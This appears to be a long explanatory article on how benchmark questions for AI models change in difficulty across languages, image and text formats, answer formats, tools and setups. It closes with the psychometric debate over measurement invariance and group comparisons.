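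*Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) found many mistranslations in EU20's version of HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending to a short description, but comparatively few in ARC. Translation errors also affect tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. In *GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026), linguists corrected machine-translated agent tasks in five languages, and scores rose by 10.9 to 32.7 points. Some of the reference answers had been mistranslated, so an agent could do a task correctly and still be marked wrong.

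Translation errors can also make a question easier. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) warns that translating a question without its context can produce inconsistencies and grammatical errors. If a Spanish question ended with the feminine article *una* and only one of its four options were feminine, a model could pick the right answer from the grammar alone.

Questions written directly in the target language can also have faults. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) audited two benchmarks for Indian languages. In one, the part that people had written in those languages had substantially more flagged questions than the translated part. Cleaning the other benchmark changed scores most in the languages whose questions had the most faults.

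Translation faults do not explain every gap, however. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) tested 12 models on reasoning problems, and average accuracy ranged from 53 percent in Italian to 16 percent in Swahili. Its audit found four serious translation defects. One caused the only two scores of zero, in Bengali and Chinese, but the other three were in languages with middling scores, so Swahili's last place must have another cause.

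### When the software misreads the answer

MGSM's scoring software has to find the final number in a model's answer. A widely used version, from the data science platform Kaggle, assumes English punctuation. Many models answering in French write 2,000 as 2.000, which the software reads as 2. It also reads 18,00, meaning 18 dollars, as 1800. Some models write their answers in Bengali numerals, which the software does not convert.

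French punctuation affects only questions about prices or large numbers, so it should show up as DIF in those questions. Bengali numerals can affect every question, but only for the models that use them. Anchoring would remove much of that loss from the DIF estimates, so those models would seem worse at mathematics in Bengali.

Peter and colleagues corrected both the software and the questions. These are four of their results, as percentages of questions answered correctly.

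| Model and language | Original | With better software | With corrected questions too | English, after both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 98.4 | 99.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Telugu | 92.8 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 99.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 91.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 81.2 | 99.6 |

GPT-5 scored almost 18 points lower on mathematics in French than in English, but nearly all of that gap came from faults in the test. For the smaller GPT OSS 20B, most of the gap between Swahili and English remained after accounting for such faults.

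The gains from better software are solid because the models' answers did not change, but the gains from corrected questions are harder to interpret. The researchers picked out questions that most of the strong models had failed, used Gemini to retranslate them, and checked whether models could now solve them. If not, they translated the question again or reworded the original. They also changed 22 of the 250 English questions. Many of the errors were real, but revising questions until models solve them will narrow the gap even if some of the original translations were fine.

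Dhar and colleagues cite the original release of MGSM and mention no corrections, so some of the DIF they found probably comes from these mistranslations. One could rerun their analysis on the corrected questions to find out how much.

### Longer text for the same question

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Lost in Translation* notes that the same content takes very different numbers of tokens in different languages. A word that is one token in English might be five in Telugu.

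Splitting Telugu text into more tokens could affect difficulty in two ways. If a model may use only a fixed number of tokens, it will run out sooner in Telugu, and problems that need long reasoning will be affected most and so show DIF. If the finer splitting makes all Telugu text harder to process, every question will become harder by a similar amount, and an analysis that relies on anchor questions will not detect the change. Dhar and colleagues allowed up to 12,000 tokens, which should be plenty for most word problems, so the limit probably explains little of their DIF.

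### How large are the gaps for the leading models?

*BenchMAX* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, early 2025) reported gaps between languages that larger models alone could not close. Such gaps have since become much smaller on Global MMLU. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each current model's scores as a percentage of its English score.

| Model | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
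| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 97.7% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On an earlier version of the page, Anthropic listed Yoruba scores ranging from 46.1 to 78.9 percent. Better translations are unlikely to explain the improvement, because those scores were based on the OpenAI translation that Singh and colleagues later built into Global MMLU. The models must have improved or seen more of the questions in training.

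These scores also limit how much the translation can have damaged the questions. If a tenth of the Yoruba questions had become unanswerable, Fable 5.2 could hardly have come within 1.5 percent of its English score. Poor wording may still hurt weaker models, which are less able to infer the intended meaning of a clumsy sentence. Haiku 5.5 scored 13 percent lower on the same Yoruba questions than it did in English.

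The smallest gaps are too small to interpret. Anthropic left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model did not answer. These made up as much as 1.7 percent of the total, more than Fable 5.2's gap in Yoruba. Global MMLU also leaves little room for higher scores. The best model that the testing firm Artificial Analysis lists in *All evaluations* averages 93.2 percent across languages on a shorter version of the benchmark.

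A model can get nearly equal totals in two languages even if some questions are harder in one than in the other. Suppose it scores 93 percent in English and 92 percent in Yoruba. Its results could differ between the languages on as few as 1 percent of the questions, if its errors overlap as much as possible, or as many as 15 percent, if they don't overlap at all. We would need its answers to individual questions to know which is closer to the truth, and with so few wrong answers, we would need many strong models to measure the shifts in difficulty.

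## Do images and prompt formats change which questions a model finds hard?

Putting a question into a picture usually makes it harder for an AI model, but how much harder varies widely between questions, so the order of difficulty changes along with the average score. The wording of the prompt, the form of the answer and the software around the model can also reorder the questions. Some apparent reordering is only chance, because a model may answer the same question differently each time.

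### Six chatbots and 931 chemistry students

Zeinfeld and colleagues, at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, compared chatbots with people on two tests that included figures and formulas. One was a chemistry test of 22 multiple-choice questions, taken by 931 high school students. The other was the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, taken by more than 4,800 people. The researchers gave each test as a PDF file to an older and a newer chatbot from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-5.2), Google (Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet). They asked for a list of final answers, and repeated this 20 times with each chatbot.

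Using logistic regression, the researchers found differential item functioning (DIF) in 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 exam questions. Two chemistry experts then examined the flagged chemistry questions. The table shows the eight they discussed.

| Question | Students correct | Chatbots correct | What the question required, according to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% | Interpreting diagrams of particles in a solution |
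| 7 | 96.8% | 66.7% | The same |
| 14 | 82.7% | 45.8% | A long calculation, and noticing that a given volume applied only to gases |
| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% | Seeing what "under the same conditions" implied |
| 12 | 56.3% | 86.5% | Knowing that table salt dissolves into ions, not atoms |
| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% | Tracking a concentration through several steps |
| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% | Applying conservation of matter to a whole experiment |
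| 19 | 37.4% | 80.2% | Assigning oxidation states by rule |

The chatbots did worse than equally able students on the first four and better on the last four. They avoided wrong answers based on common student misconceptions but had trouble with diagrams that left out the water molecules. Students had learned to read such diagrams, much as test-takers must learn which parts of a drawing count as missing.

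The students and chatbots had similar average scores on the chemistry test, 71 and 76 percent. But across the 22 questions, the correlation between the two groups' success rates was about −0.07, so knowing which questions were hard for the students barely helps predict which were hard for the chatbots.

### How far can one trust those flags?

In the 50 placebo runs that replaced the chatbots with random students, logistic regression flagged no questions on the exam, but on the chemistry test it raised false alarms, mostly for questions 5, 9 and 10, which barely separated strong students from weak ones. The researchers therefore recommend logistic regression only for questions whose correlation with the rest of the test is at least 0.2. This rule removes question 5 from the ten flagged chemistry questions.

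They also tried the Mantel–Haenszel method, which flagged 17 chemistry questions and 29 exam questions, but judged it too noisy to use alone. Its false alarms were spread over many questions, but there were few of them. It produced 28 in 1,100 checks on the chemistry test (2.5 percent) and 67 in 2,000 on the exam (3.4 percent), both fewer than a 5 percent significance level allows. Logistic regression produced at least 31 on the chemistry test, so it had a clear advantage only on the exam.

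The two methods also disagreed, which worried the researchers. In their tables, the methods give the advantage to opposite groups on all 20 questions that both flagged. For question 6, the Mantel–Haenszel table shows an advantage for the chatbots, although 92 percent of the students and only 48 percent of the chatbots answered it correctly. A reversed sign would explain the disagreement, so the disagreement is poor evidence that Mantel–Haenszel is noisy.

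A bigger problem for both methods is that the 120 sets of answers came from only six chatbots, and repeated runs of the same chatbot are not independent test-takers. The placebo runs used independent students, so they could not show how often six randomly chosen chatbots would seem to differ from people by chance.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. The newer chatbots may have seen some questions in training, and a single score may not capture ability on such varied tasks. The experts knew which questions the analysis had flagged and in which direction, and they did not check whether unflagged questions also had diagrams or subtle wording. Asking only for final answers may have hurt the chatbots' performance on long calculations. Nobody gave the chatbots question 6 in words, so we can't be sure the diagram caused their difficulty.

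### Simple tasks that models still fail

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a Google benchmark, gives broader evidence that models have trouble with pictures. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues wrote 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Eighteen models answered each prompt six times. The five best were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try.

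Errors of visual perception made up 73 percent of all wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent) and miscounting objects (23 percent). An AI model classified the errors, and a second model put the share for visual perception at 72 percent. Many errors would have involved pictures in any case, because 58 percent of the prompts had them, but the figures imply that models gave wrong answers at least about twice as often to prompts with pictures as to prompts without.

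People and models found different tasks hard. People were right on 76 percent of mathematical and algorithmic tasks and 84 percent of visual ones, while models were right on 98 percent and 83 percent. Across 19 kinds of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Logical deduction was the hardest for people, but models almost always solved it. Counting objects was among the easiest for people and the hardest for models.

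The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of several models had failed, so this order of difficulty may not hold for ordinary questions. The people also worked without calculators and made slips, such as leaving one out when listing the capital letters in a sentence. The human and model averages come from different sets of tasks, but this probably doesn't explain the reversal, because five models that attempted all the tasks the people did showed the same pattern.

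Some visual tasks are much harder for models than for people. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used 85 tasks that require looking around a picture, such as counting connected regions. Three people averaged 96.1 percent, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6 percent. The models mostly succeeded on different tasks, but luck may explain much of that, because GPT-5.5 succeeded on only nine tasks and Claude Fable 5 on three.

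### The same question as text and as an image

Isolating the effect of a picture requires keeping the question the same. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) reports that a model scored 47 percent on the exam's text-only questions and 71 percent on those with figures. After further training on text, and with documents to consult, it scored 83 percent on the text-only questions and 68 percent on those with figures. Figures were concentrated in questions about reactor components, so both gaps partly reflect the subject being tested.

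Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, avoided this problem by using four subjects that each have one standard notation in text and another in pictures. A chess position can be written as a line of letters and numbers or drawn as a board. A tune can be written in letters or as sheet music, a molecule as a string of symbols or a structural diagram, and a network as a table of zeros and ones or a drawing of dots and lines. They gave 3,200 four-option questions to 21 models in both forms. The table shows the increase in difficulty, in logits, for two of the stronger models.

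| Subject | GPT-5: text / image | Increase in difficulty | Claude Opus 4.1: text / image | Increase in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0% / 74.6% | −0.2 | 80.6% / 71.8% | 0.5 |
| Chemistry | 91.0% / 75.8% | 1.2 | 94.5% / 85.1% | 1.1 |
| Music | 80.6% / 34.3% | 2.1 | 58.1% / 34.8% | 1.0 |
| Networks | 79.1% / 68.4% | 0.6 | 97.4% / 39.4% | 4.1 |

Pictures changed the difficulty of some subjects much more than others for each model. Chess was slightly easier for GPT-5 as a picture, and music was much harder. For Claude Opus 4.1, networks went from the easiest subject to nearly the hardest. Each subject had 800 questions, so chance explains little of these differences. Guessing makes the increase in difficulty for music look smaller than it is, because both models' scores on sheet music were not far above the 25 percent expected from random choices.

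The two models' scores also fell most in different subjects. An analyst could not correct for the picture form by subtracting the same number from every score, or even a separate number for each question.

How often a model gives the same answer to a question in both forms roughly indicates whether the same questions stay hard. GPT-5 answered 80.4 percent of the questions correctly as text and 63.2 percent as images. If success in one form were unrelated to success in the other, its two answers would match on about 53 percent of the questions. If it solved in text every question that it solved as an image, they could match on up to 83 percent. They matched on 62.7 percent, so the questions it found hard as text were only weakly related to those it found hard as images.

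Random variation between runs could also lower agreement, but it probably isn't the main cause. When GPT-5 received both the text and the picture, its answers matched its text-only answers on 87.6 percent of the questions. Random variation could explain the much lower agreement between text-only and image-only answers only if GPT-5's answers varied far more from run to run when it saw just the picture.

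### When the picture contains the same words

Showing a model a picture of a printed question instead of the text can change its answer, even though the picture doesn't require a different kind of reading, as a drawing of a chessboard does when it replaces a line of letters. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same questions as text, as an image of that text, and as a mixture. Among questions whose text the model could copy out correctly, the share it answered the same way in all three forms ranged from 6.6 percent for the weakest model to 90.7 percent for GPT-5-mini.

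The researchers turned off the randomness in the models' word choice, so chance should have had little effect. They also wrote new systems of equations that no model could have memorized. Some models did better on images, but most still did better on text, so familiarity with the text versions of old benchmarks cannot fully explain the difference.

In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), Sun, Yuan and colleagues suggest a different cause. They examined more than 5,000 errors by seven models and found that when the question was an image, most of the models skipped the step-by-step working and gave answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter. Qwen3-VL-8B initially solved 94 percent of a set of grade-school math problems as text but only 31 percent as images. The gap closed when the researchers trained models to produce their usual working in response to images.

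Skipping steps should hurt a long calculation more than a question about a single fact. The results fit this, since the largest losses were in mathematics and losses on knowledge questions were usually modest. In a DIF analysis, the multi-step questions would look too hard in image form, even if the model had read every word correctly. GPT-5.2 showed no such loss, however, scoring 96 percent on the same math problems as text and 97 percent as images.

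Sun and colleagues argue that the gap is partly an artifact of how researchers make the images. Changing the font alone changed accuracy by up to 38 percentage points, and a font imitating handwriting lowered it the most. In a separate check, two models copied the handwritten text with few errors, and those errors did not predict wrong answers. Van Sprang and colleagues had found that font made no difference, but they measured whether answers stayed the same, not whether they were correct.

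Real documents gave very different results from artificial images. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 52 percent when given plain text and 77 percent when given pictures of the pages. The researchers think models have seen many such pages in training. On questions about Wikipedia articles, GPT-5.2 did slightly better with text.

Replacing a word with a picture of the thing it names lowers models' accuracy more than changing the font does. In *TokenSwap* (2026), replacing one concept with a picture lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points, and replacing more concepts lowered it by about 20. Adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by no more than one point, so the extra input did not cause the drop.

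### Why can a wordless puzzle be harder for a model?

The Army Beta's designers removed words because many recruits could not read them, but AI models usually find words easier than pictures. Tang and colleagues explain that developers typically build a vision model around a language model already trained on a great deal of text. Text goes straight into the language model, while a picture first passes through a separate component that cuts it into patches and converts them into a form the language model can use. This process can lose details. In the network drawings, models made serious mistakes about lines that crossed near the edge of a patch.

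A text version of the invented matrix item from earlier leaves out part of the task. A model that reads "square, one dot, vertical stripes" only has to find the rules, without picking the figure apart or counting anything. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026) says of earlier research on matrix puzzles that putting the figures into words already solves part of the problem.

Taking out the words therefore removes demands on language but adds demands on perception, and which form is harder depends on which demands the test-taker finds more difficult. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh used Raven-style matrices in both forms. People averaged 81 percent on drawings but about 44 percent on matrices made of letters and symbols, while models generally did better on the symbols. The two forms contained different puzzles, though,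 so the symbol puzzles may simply have been harder, and only nine people took each version of the symbol test.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used the same 480 puzzles as images and as text. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change. The test-taker must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. In the text form, numbers stand for the colors.

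| Test-taker | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 66.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 60.2% | 5.2% |
| People | Not tested | 73.0% |

Despite the drop, the models may still have been able to reason about the puzzles. The researchers asked them to state each rule in words and repeated the image test with programming tools. With the tools, Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5 percent of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 5.8 percent. Models often got the size of the grid wrong. They also had to write their answers as rows of numbers, while people drew theirs in an editor.

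The text form was also flawed, because it gave models clues that the pictures did not contain. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their color, and removed the first two. The numbers were arbitrary labels, but Gemini's rule happened to fit the examples. When o3 worked from text, about 27 percent of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 percent for people. The high text scores therefore overstate how often the models found the intended rule, and the low image scores understate it.

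We can't tell from these results whether the puzzles kept their order of difficulty. Without tools, o3 solved only about 27 of the 480 as images, so nearly all the puzzles were too hard to rank. The models are also from 2025, and the gap may be much smaller today.

A program can have a similar order of difficulty to people. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) describes an older program that compares the structure of drawings. The program failed four of Raven's matrices, all among the six that people find hardest.

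### How much of a question's difficulty comes from its picture?

A question may contain a picture that nobody needs. For example, a model may identify an artist from the text alone. In *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026), Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues measured this by giving 24 models the same questions in four ways: with the picture and the text, with only one of them, and with neither. They then extended item response theory so that ability depends on what the model receives:

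θ = θ_base + I × θ_image + T × θ_text + I × T × θ_cross

I is 1 if the model sees the picture and 0 if not, and T is the equivalent for the text. The last term counts only when the model has both, so it represents the ability to combine them. Difficulty has four matching parts, but the researchers subtract the last three from the first, because each piece of information makes the question easier.

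On one benchmark of college-level questions, the best model was good at combining pictures and text, while the next two relied mostly on text. The models' total scores therefore partly measured different abilities, which is a common source of differential item functioning (DIF).

The researchers also asked nine online workers to answer 200 questions from each of three benchmarks, to test whether people and models most needed both the picture and the text on the same questions. The correlations between people and models were 0.35, 0.08 and −0.16. These are weak evidence that people and models differ, because the workers often disagreed with one another. On the benchmark with the negative correlation, they answered 23 percent of the questions correctly even with both the picture and the text.

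### Chance or a shift in difficulty?

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in format A and wrongly in format B. Format B may be harder, or the model may have been lucky in format A. We can't determine which from a single answer in each format.

| Question | Success rate in format A | Success rate in format B | Chance that one answer in each format gives different results |
|---|---|---|---|
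| Unstable but not shifted | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shifted | 90% | 40% | 58% |

The first question is equally hard in both formats, while the second is 2.6 logits harder in format B. A study that asked each question once per format would find almost the same amount of inconsistency for both. Twenty answers in each format would usually be enough to show which question had changed in difficulty.

A real shift on one question counts as differential item functioning (DIF) only if it differs from the shift on the other questions. If only one model is affected, the result may not generalize to other models. To establish DIF between formats, researchers need to collect repeated answers from many models and subtract the typical shift across questions from each question's shift.

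Kelly and colleagues come close to this design. Their 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original task and three versions altered slightly, for example by changing names, reordering clauses or rearranging a picture. For the five best models, the chance of solving all four versions four times each averaged 85.8 percent. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from 100 percent came from prompts that a model failed all six times. The other half came from random instability, meaning prompts that a model solved only some of the time.

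Small changes to a question sometimes altered its difficulty for most models. In one family of spatial tasks, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models answered it correctly in 28 percent of runs, compared with 97 percent for the other three versions, a difference of about 4.3 logits. The researchers picked this example because it is striking, but failures were concentrated in other families too. In families that at least three models failed, the worst version accounted for 61 percent of the failures on average, compared with the 43 percent expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random version.

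On average, the original tasks and the altered versions were about equally hard, so someone who compared only the total scores would conclude that the alterations didn't matter. A difference in difficulty between a task and its altered version is not strictly DIF between two wordings of one question, because an alteration could also change the correct answer.

Familiar wording can also mislead models. In 8 percent of the wrong answers, a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that had changed.

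### Option order, answer format and scoring

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can change the question's difficulty without changing the total test score. If a model picks the correct option half the time and the first option the other half, it will always be right when the correct option comes first and right half the time when it doesn't. If the options in a long four-option test are shuffled, the model will still score about 62.5 percent, but different questions will be easier. Shuffling them again for every run would spread the advantage of having the correct option first evenly over the questions.

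Haznitrama and colleagues gave models 200 symbol matrices twice, once with eight answer options and once with none. Guessing should raise scores when options are given. The third column estimates each model's score without options, assuming that the model picks at random when it cannot solve a matrix.

| Model | With eight options | Expected without options | Actual score without options |
|---|---|---|---|
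| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 47.4% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 49.7% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 64.6% | 55.5% |

GPT-5 did better than expected without answer options, and the other two models did worse. Each model answered each question only once in each format, so the exact differences are uncertain. But the format seems to favor some models over others, so it could change their ranking. The options may help a model rule out wrong answers, or they may distract it.

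Some sensitivity to format comes from the scoring. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 95 percent of the grade-school math problems both when everything was text and when everything was in one image, but only 4.5 percent when the problem was an image and the instructions were text. The model could evidently read the problems and do the arithmetic, so its score probably fell because of how it presented its answers or because it left out its working. Similarly, van Sprang and colleagues marked answers wrong if they were not in the required form, and cut off long answers.

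Scoring cannot explain everything, though. In the grid puzzles, most wrong answers had a valid form but the wrong contents. For *Humanity's First Exam*, an AI judge compared each response with the correct answer, so an unusual format mattered less. A second AI model checked the responses marked wrong and flagged only 3 percent of them as possibly right.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, only Anthropic's models refused any prompts, and the refusals were concentrated in a few families of tasks. A comparison between companies would probably show DIF on those tasks, even if Anthropic's models could easily have solved them. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures, which is reasonable for measuring reliability but would be misleading for measuring perception or reasoning.

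### Tools, effort and the setup around a model

Programming tools can also change the order of difficulty. When Beger and colleagues let o3 write and run Python programs, its score on the image puzzles rose from 5.6 to 29.2 percent, probably because it could use image-processing software. This made the image puzzles about 1.9 logits easier. Its score on the text puzzles hardly changed, from 77.1 to 75.6 percent.

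The amount of reasoning a model does before it answers can also change which questions are hard for it. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high and low effort and measured how reliably it solved whole families of tasks.

| Kind of task | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and algorithmic | 97.5% | 55.1% |
| Visual | 69.9% | 66.8% |

The mathematical tasks were much easier than the visual ones at high effort but harder at low effort. The measure magnifies small differences because it requires 16 correct answers in a row. If errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, a score of 55 percent would mean that the model got about 96 percent of individual answers right. Even so, which kind of task was harder depended on the effort setting, which users can change.

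ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which models must discover the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models but 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to the test's organizer, ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, published the same month, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard setup.

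Claude is therefore about nine points ahead when both models use the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra is 21 points ahead when each model's highest reported score is used, but those scores come from different setups. Using the same setup is fairer, although it can still suit one model better than another.

The totals do not show whether the adapted setup helped equally in every environment. If it helped mainly in environments that require long exploration, for example, those environments would show DIF between the two setups. To find out, researchers would need results from several models in each environment, with repeated runs under both setups.

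## Must every item work alike before scores can be compared?

Scores can sometimes be compared even when some items work differently across groups. A few shifted items may hardly change a group's average score, and shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. But many methodologists hold that nobody should compare group averages without scalar invariance, which means that equally able people have equal expected scores. Others think this rule forbids useful comparisons and still fails to prevent some of the worst errors. The two sides disagree because they have different views of what a difference between two groups' scores represents.

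### What four shifted items do to a total score

Suppose a test has 20 items and a pass mark of 12, and Frank has a 60 percent chance of solving each item, so his expected score is 12. Pietro is equally able, but some items may work differently for Italian speakers. "Harder" in the table means that Pietro's chance of solving the item is lower than Frank's by the stated number of percentage points.

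| Items that work differently for Pietro | Pietro's expected score | Pietro's chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 60% |
| Four items, each 15 points harder | 11.4 | 49% |
| Two items 15 points harder and two 15 points easier | 12.0 | 60% |
| All 20 items, each 3 points harder | 11.4 | 49% |

If Pietro's chance of answering correctly is 15 percentage points lower on each of four items, his expected score falls by 4 × 0.15 = 0.6 of an item. A shift of that size would explain a fifth of a three-item gap between group averages, but all of a 0.6-item gap. It matters more to a man near the pass mark, whose chance of passing the test falls by 11 percentage points.

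When two of the four items favor each group, the effects cancel, but only if everyone takes the whole test. A short form with both of the items that are harder for Pietro's group and neither of the easier ones would lower his expected score by 0.3 of an item. The effects may also not cancel at other levels of ability, because a shift in difficulty that lowers the chance of success by 15 percentage points on an item of medium difficulty lowers it much less on one that nearly everyone solves.

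In the bottom row, Pietro again loses 0.6 of an item, but no item stands out, so an analysis of differential item functioning (DIF) would find nothing. The shifts only have to average zero for the total to be fair. This is a weaker condition than invariance on every item, but we cannot confirm it from the answers alone.

### The case for requiring invariance

In their review *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022) trace the usual levels of invariance to Meredith (1993). Their example is a set of three questions about whether a country should welcome immigrants, support them on arrival and encourage them to come. If one question sounds harsher in German than in English, Germans will seem more hostile than Americans with the same attitudes. The researchers therefore allow comparisons of averages only under scalar invariance, or under a partial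 version of it in which at least two items work alike across groups.

Anyone who adds up the answers and compares the totals assumes that a point is worth the same in both groups, even without testing it. According to Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Meuleman and colleagues make this argument in their 2022 reply to the critics. On their view, simple totals rest on stronger assumptions than factor analysis does, and nobody has tested them. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) found that published studies rarely included invariance tests and that violations were frequent.

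A failed test can also help researchers discover that respondents misunderstood a question. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a study by Meitinger of national pride in five countries, where scalar invariance failed. Meitinger asked respondents what they had in mind when they answered. Many Mexicans thought a question about pride in the country's social security system was about public safety, and mentioned violence. Americans mostly thought of retirement benefits and Spaniards of health care. Comparing countries on an average that includes this question means comparing opinions about different things.

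### The case against

The political scientists Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, argued that researchers should judge a measure mainly by how it relates to things outside it. Their example was an index of "emancipative values," which concern personal freedom and equality. The answers that make up such an index may not correlate well among individuals, yet the countries' averages can still be strongly related to other features of those countries. In a reply to a critic, which Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complained more bluntly that demanding internal coherence leads scholars to reject measures that are strongly linked to the outcomes they ought to predict.

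Welzel and colleagues renewed the criticism in a 2021 article. In a later rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert argue that non-invariance is an arithmetic artifact that arises when groups with very different averages answer on a scale with fixed ends. Suppose, for example, that 50 percent of one group solve test item A and 80 percent solve item B. If a second group's ability is two logits higher and both items work the same way in both groups, its success rates will be 88 and 97 percent. The gap between the items shrinks from 30 percentage points to 9, and an analyst who fits straight lines to these data may conclude that the items work differently in the two groups.

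Item response theory avoids this false alarm because its curves flatten near 0 and 100 percent, so the objection is a better reason to choose a suitable model than to give up the check.

Welzel and colleagues also argue, in Bratt's summary, that averaging over many people removes most measurement error. This is true of random slips but not of DIF. If four items are harder for every Italian speaker, the average score of a million Italian speakers will still be 0.6 of an item too low. Bratt makes the same point about systematic errors.

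Robitzsch and Lüdtke, two other critics whom Bratt discusses, deny that a meaningful comparison requires invariance, though they do not reject invariance tests as a way of exploring data. An average can be well defined even if its parts differ. A drug that lowers blood pressure by 5 points in women and 15 in men has an average effect of 10 in a population that is half women, and a doctor can use that number. Likewise, if Italian speakers do 5 points worse on half of the items and 15 points worse on the rest, they do 10 points worse on the test on average. But this gap depends on the mix of items, just as the drug's average effect depends on the share of women.

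### A difference in what?

Bratt explains the disagreement by distinguishing two kinds of measurement. In a formative measure, the items add up to the thing measured. A survey of drinking might ask about beer, wine and spirits and add up the units of alcohol. Suppose people in two countries drink the same amount, but mostly beer in one and mostly wine in the other. Both the beer and wine questions would show DIF, yet the total would be right. Removing the wine question would make the country that drinks mostly wine appear to drink less than the other.

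In a reflective measure, the items are signs of an underlying trait. The Army Beta gave a point for drawing a tennis net only because success was supposed to indicate general ability, so a difference caused by unfamiliarity with tennis should not have affected the total. Meuleman and colleagues have reflective measures in mind, while critics who defend simple totals are often thinking of formative measures.

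The choice between them depends on the claim being made. "Model X answers more of these 1,000 questions correctly in French than in Swahili" is true whether or not any question has DIF. "Model X reasons worse in Swahili" is about an ability inferred from the answers, and it can be false if some questions have DIF. The first claim is safer but may be of little interest, since it depends on which questions the test happens to include. A formative total needs a good reason for its mix of items, and MMLU's heavy weighting of law over chemistry is hard to justify as a measure of what users need.

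The answer also depends on whether the scores are used to compare groups or individuals. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *The mismeasure of culture*, argue that the demand for invariance arose from concern about fairness when institutions select individuals, and that its assumptions are usually irrelevant to comparing societies. Even by their argument, the Beta should have met the demand, because the army used it to sort individual men.

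Scalar invariance may not be enough for comparing individuals. Sočan, in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that people from different groups with the same total score can have different expected abilities, unless the groups also have equal average ability and equally reliable scores. Suppose a perfectly fair test has a reliability of 0.8 in two groups, which average 60 and 50. One man from each group scores 60. A score above the group's average is partly luck, so the best estimate for the man from the lower-scoring group is 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 58, while for the other man it is 60. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, warn that for tests like the Beta, whose items are simply right or wrong, it is only partly true that scalar invariance makes group averages comparable.

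### Can links with outside criteria replace invariance?

A biased score can still relate to other measures exactly as a theory predicts. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, a reply to Welzel and colleagues that draws on simulations and earlier research into intelligence and response styles. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on Kusano and colleagues' article, describes a simulation of country averages in which some items were shifted. The shifts generally made correlations with outside measures weaker and less stable, but strengthened them when the bias ran in the same direction as the real differences.

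This could have happened with Brigham's ranking of immigrants by country of birth. The countries at the top were richer and had more schools. If Brigham had correlated the scores with national wealth, the result would probably have looked like strong support for the ranking. But men from poorer countries were more likely to find pencils, printed drawings and timed tests unfamiliar, so bias in the test would have produced the same correlation.

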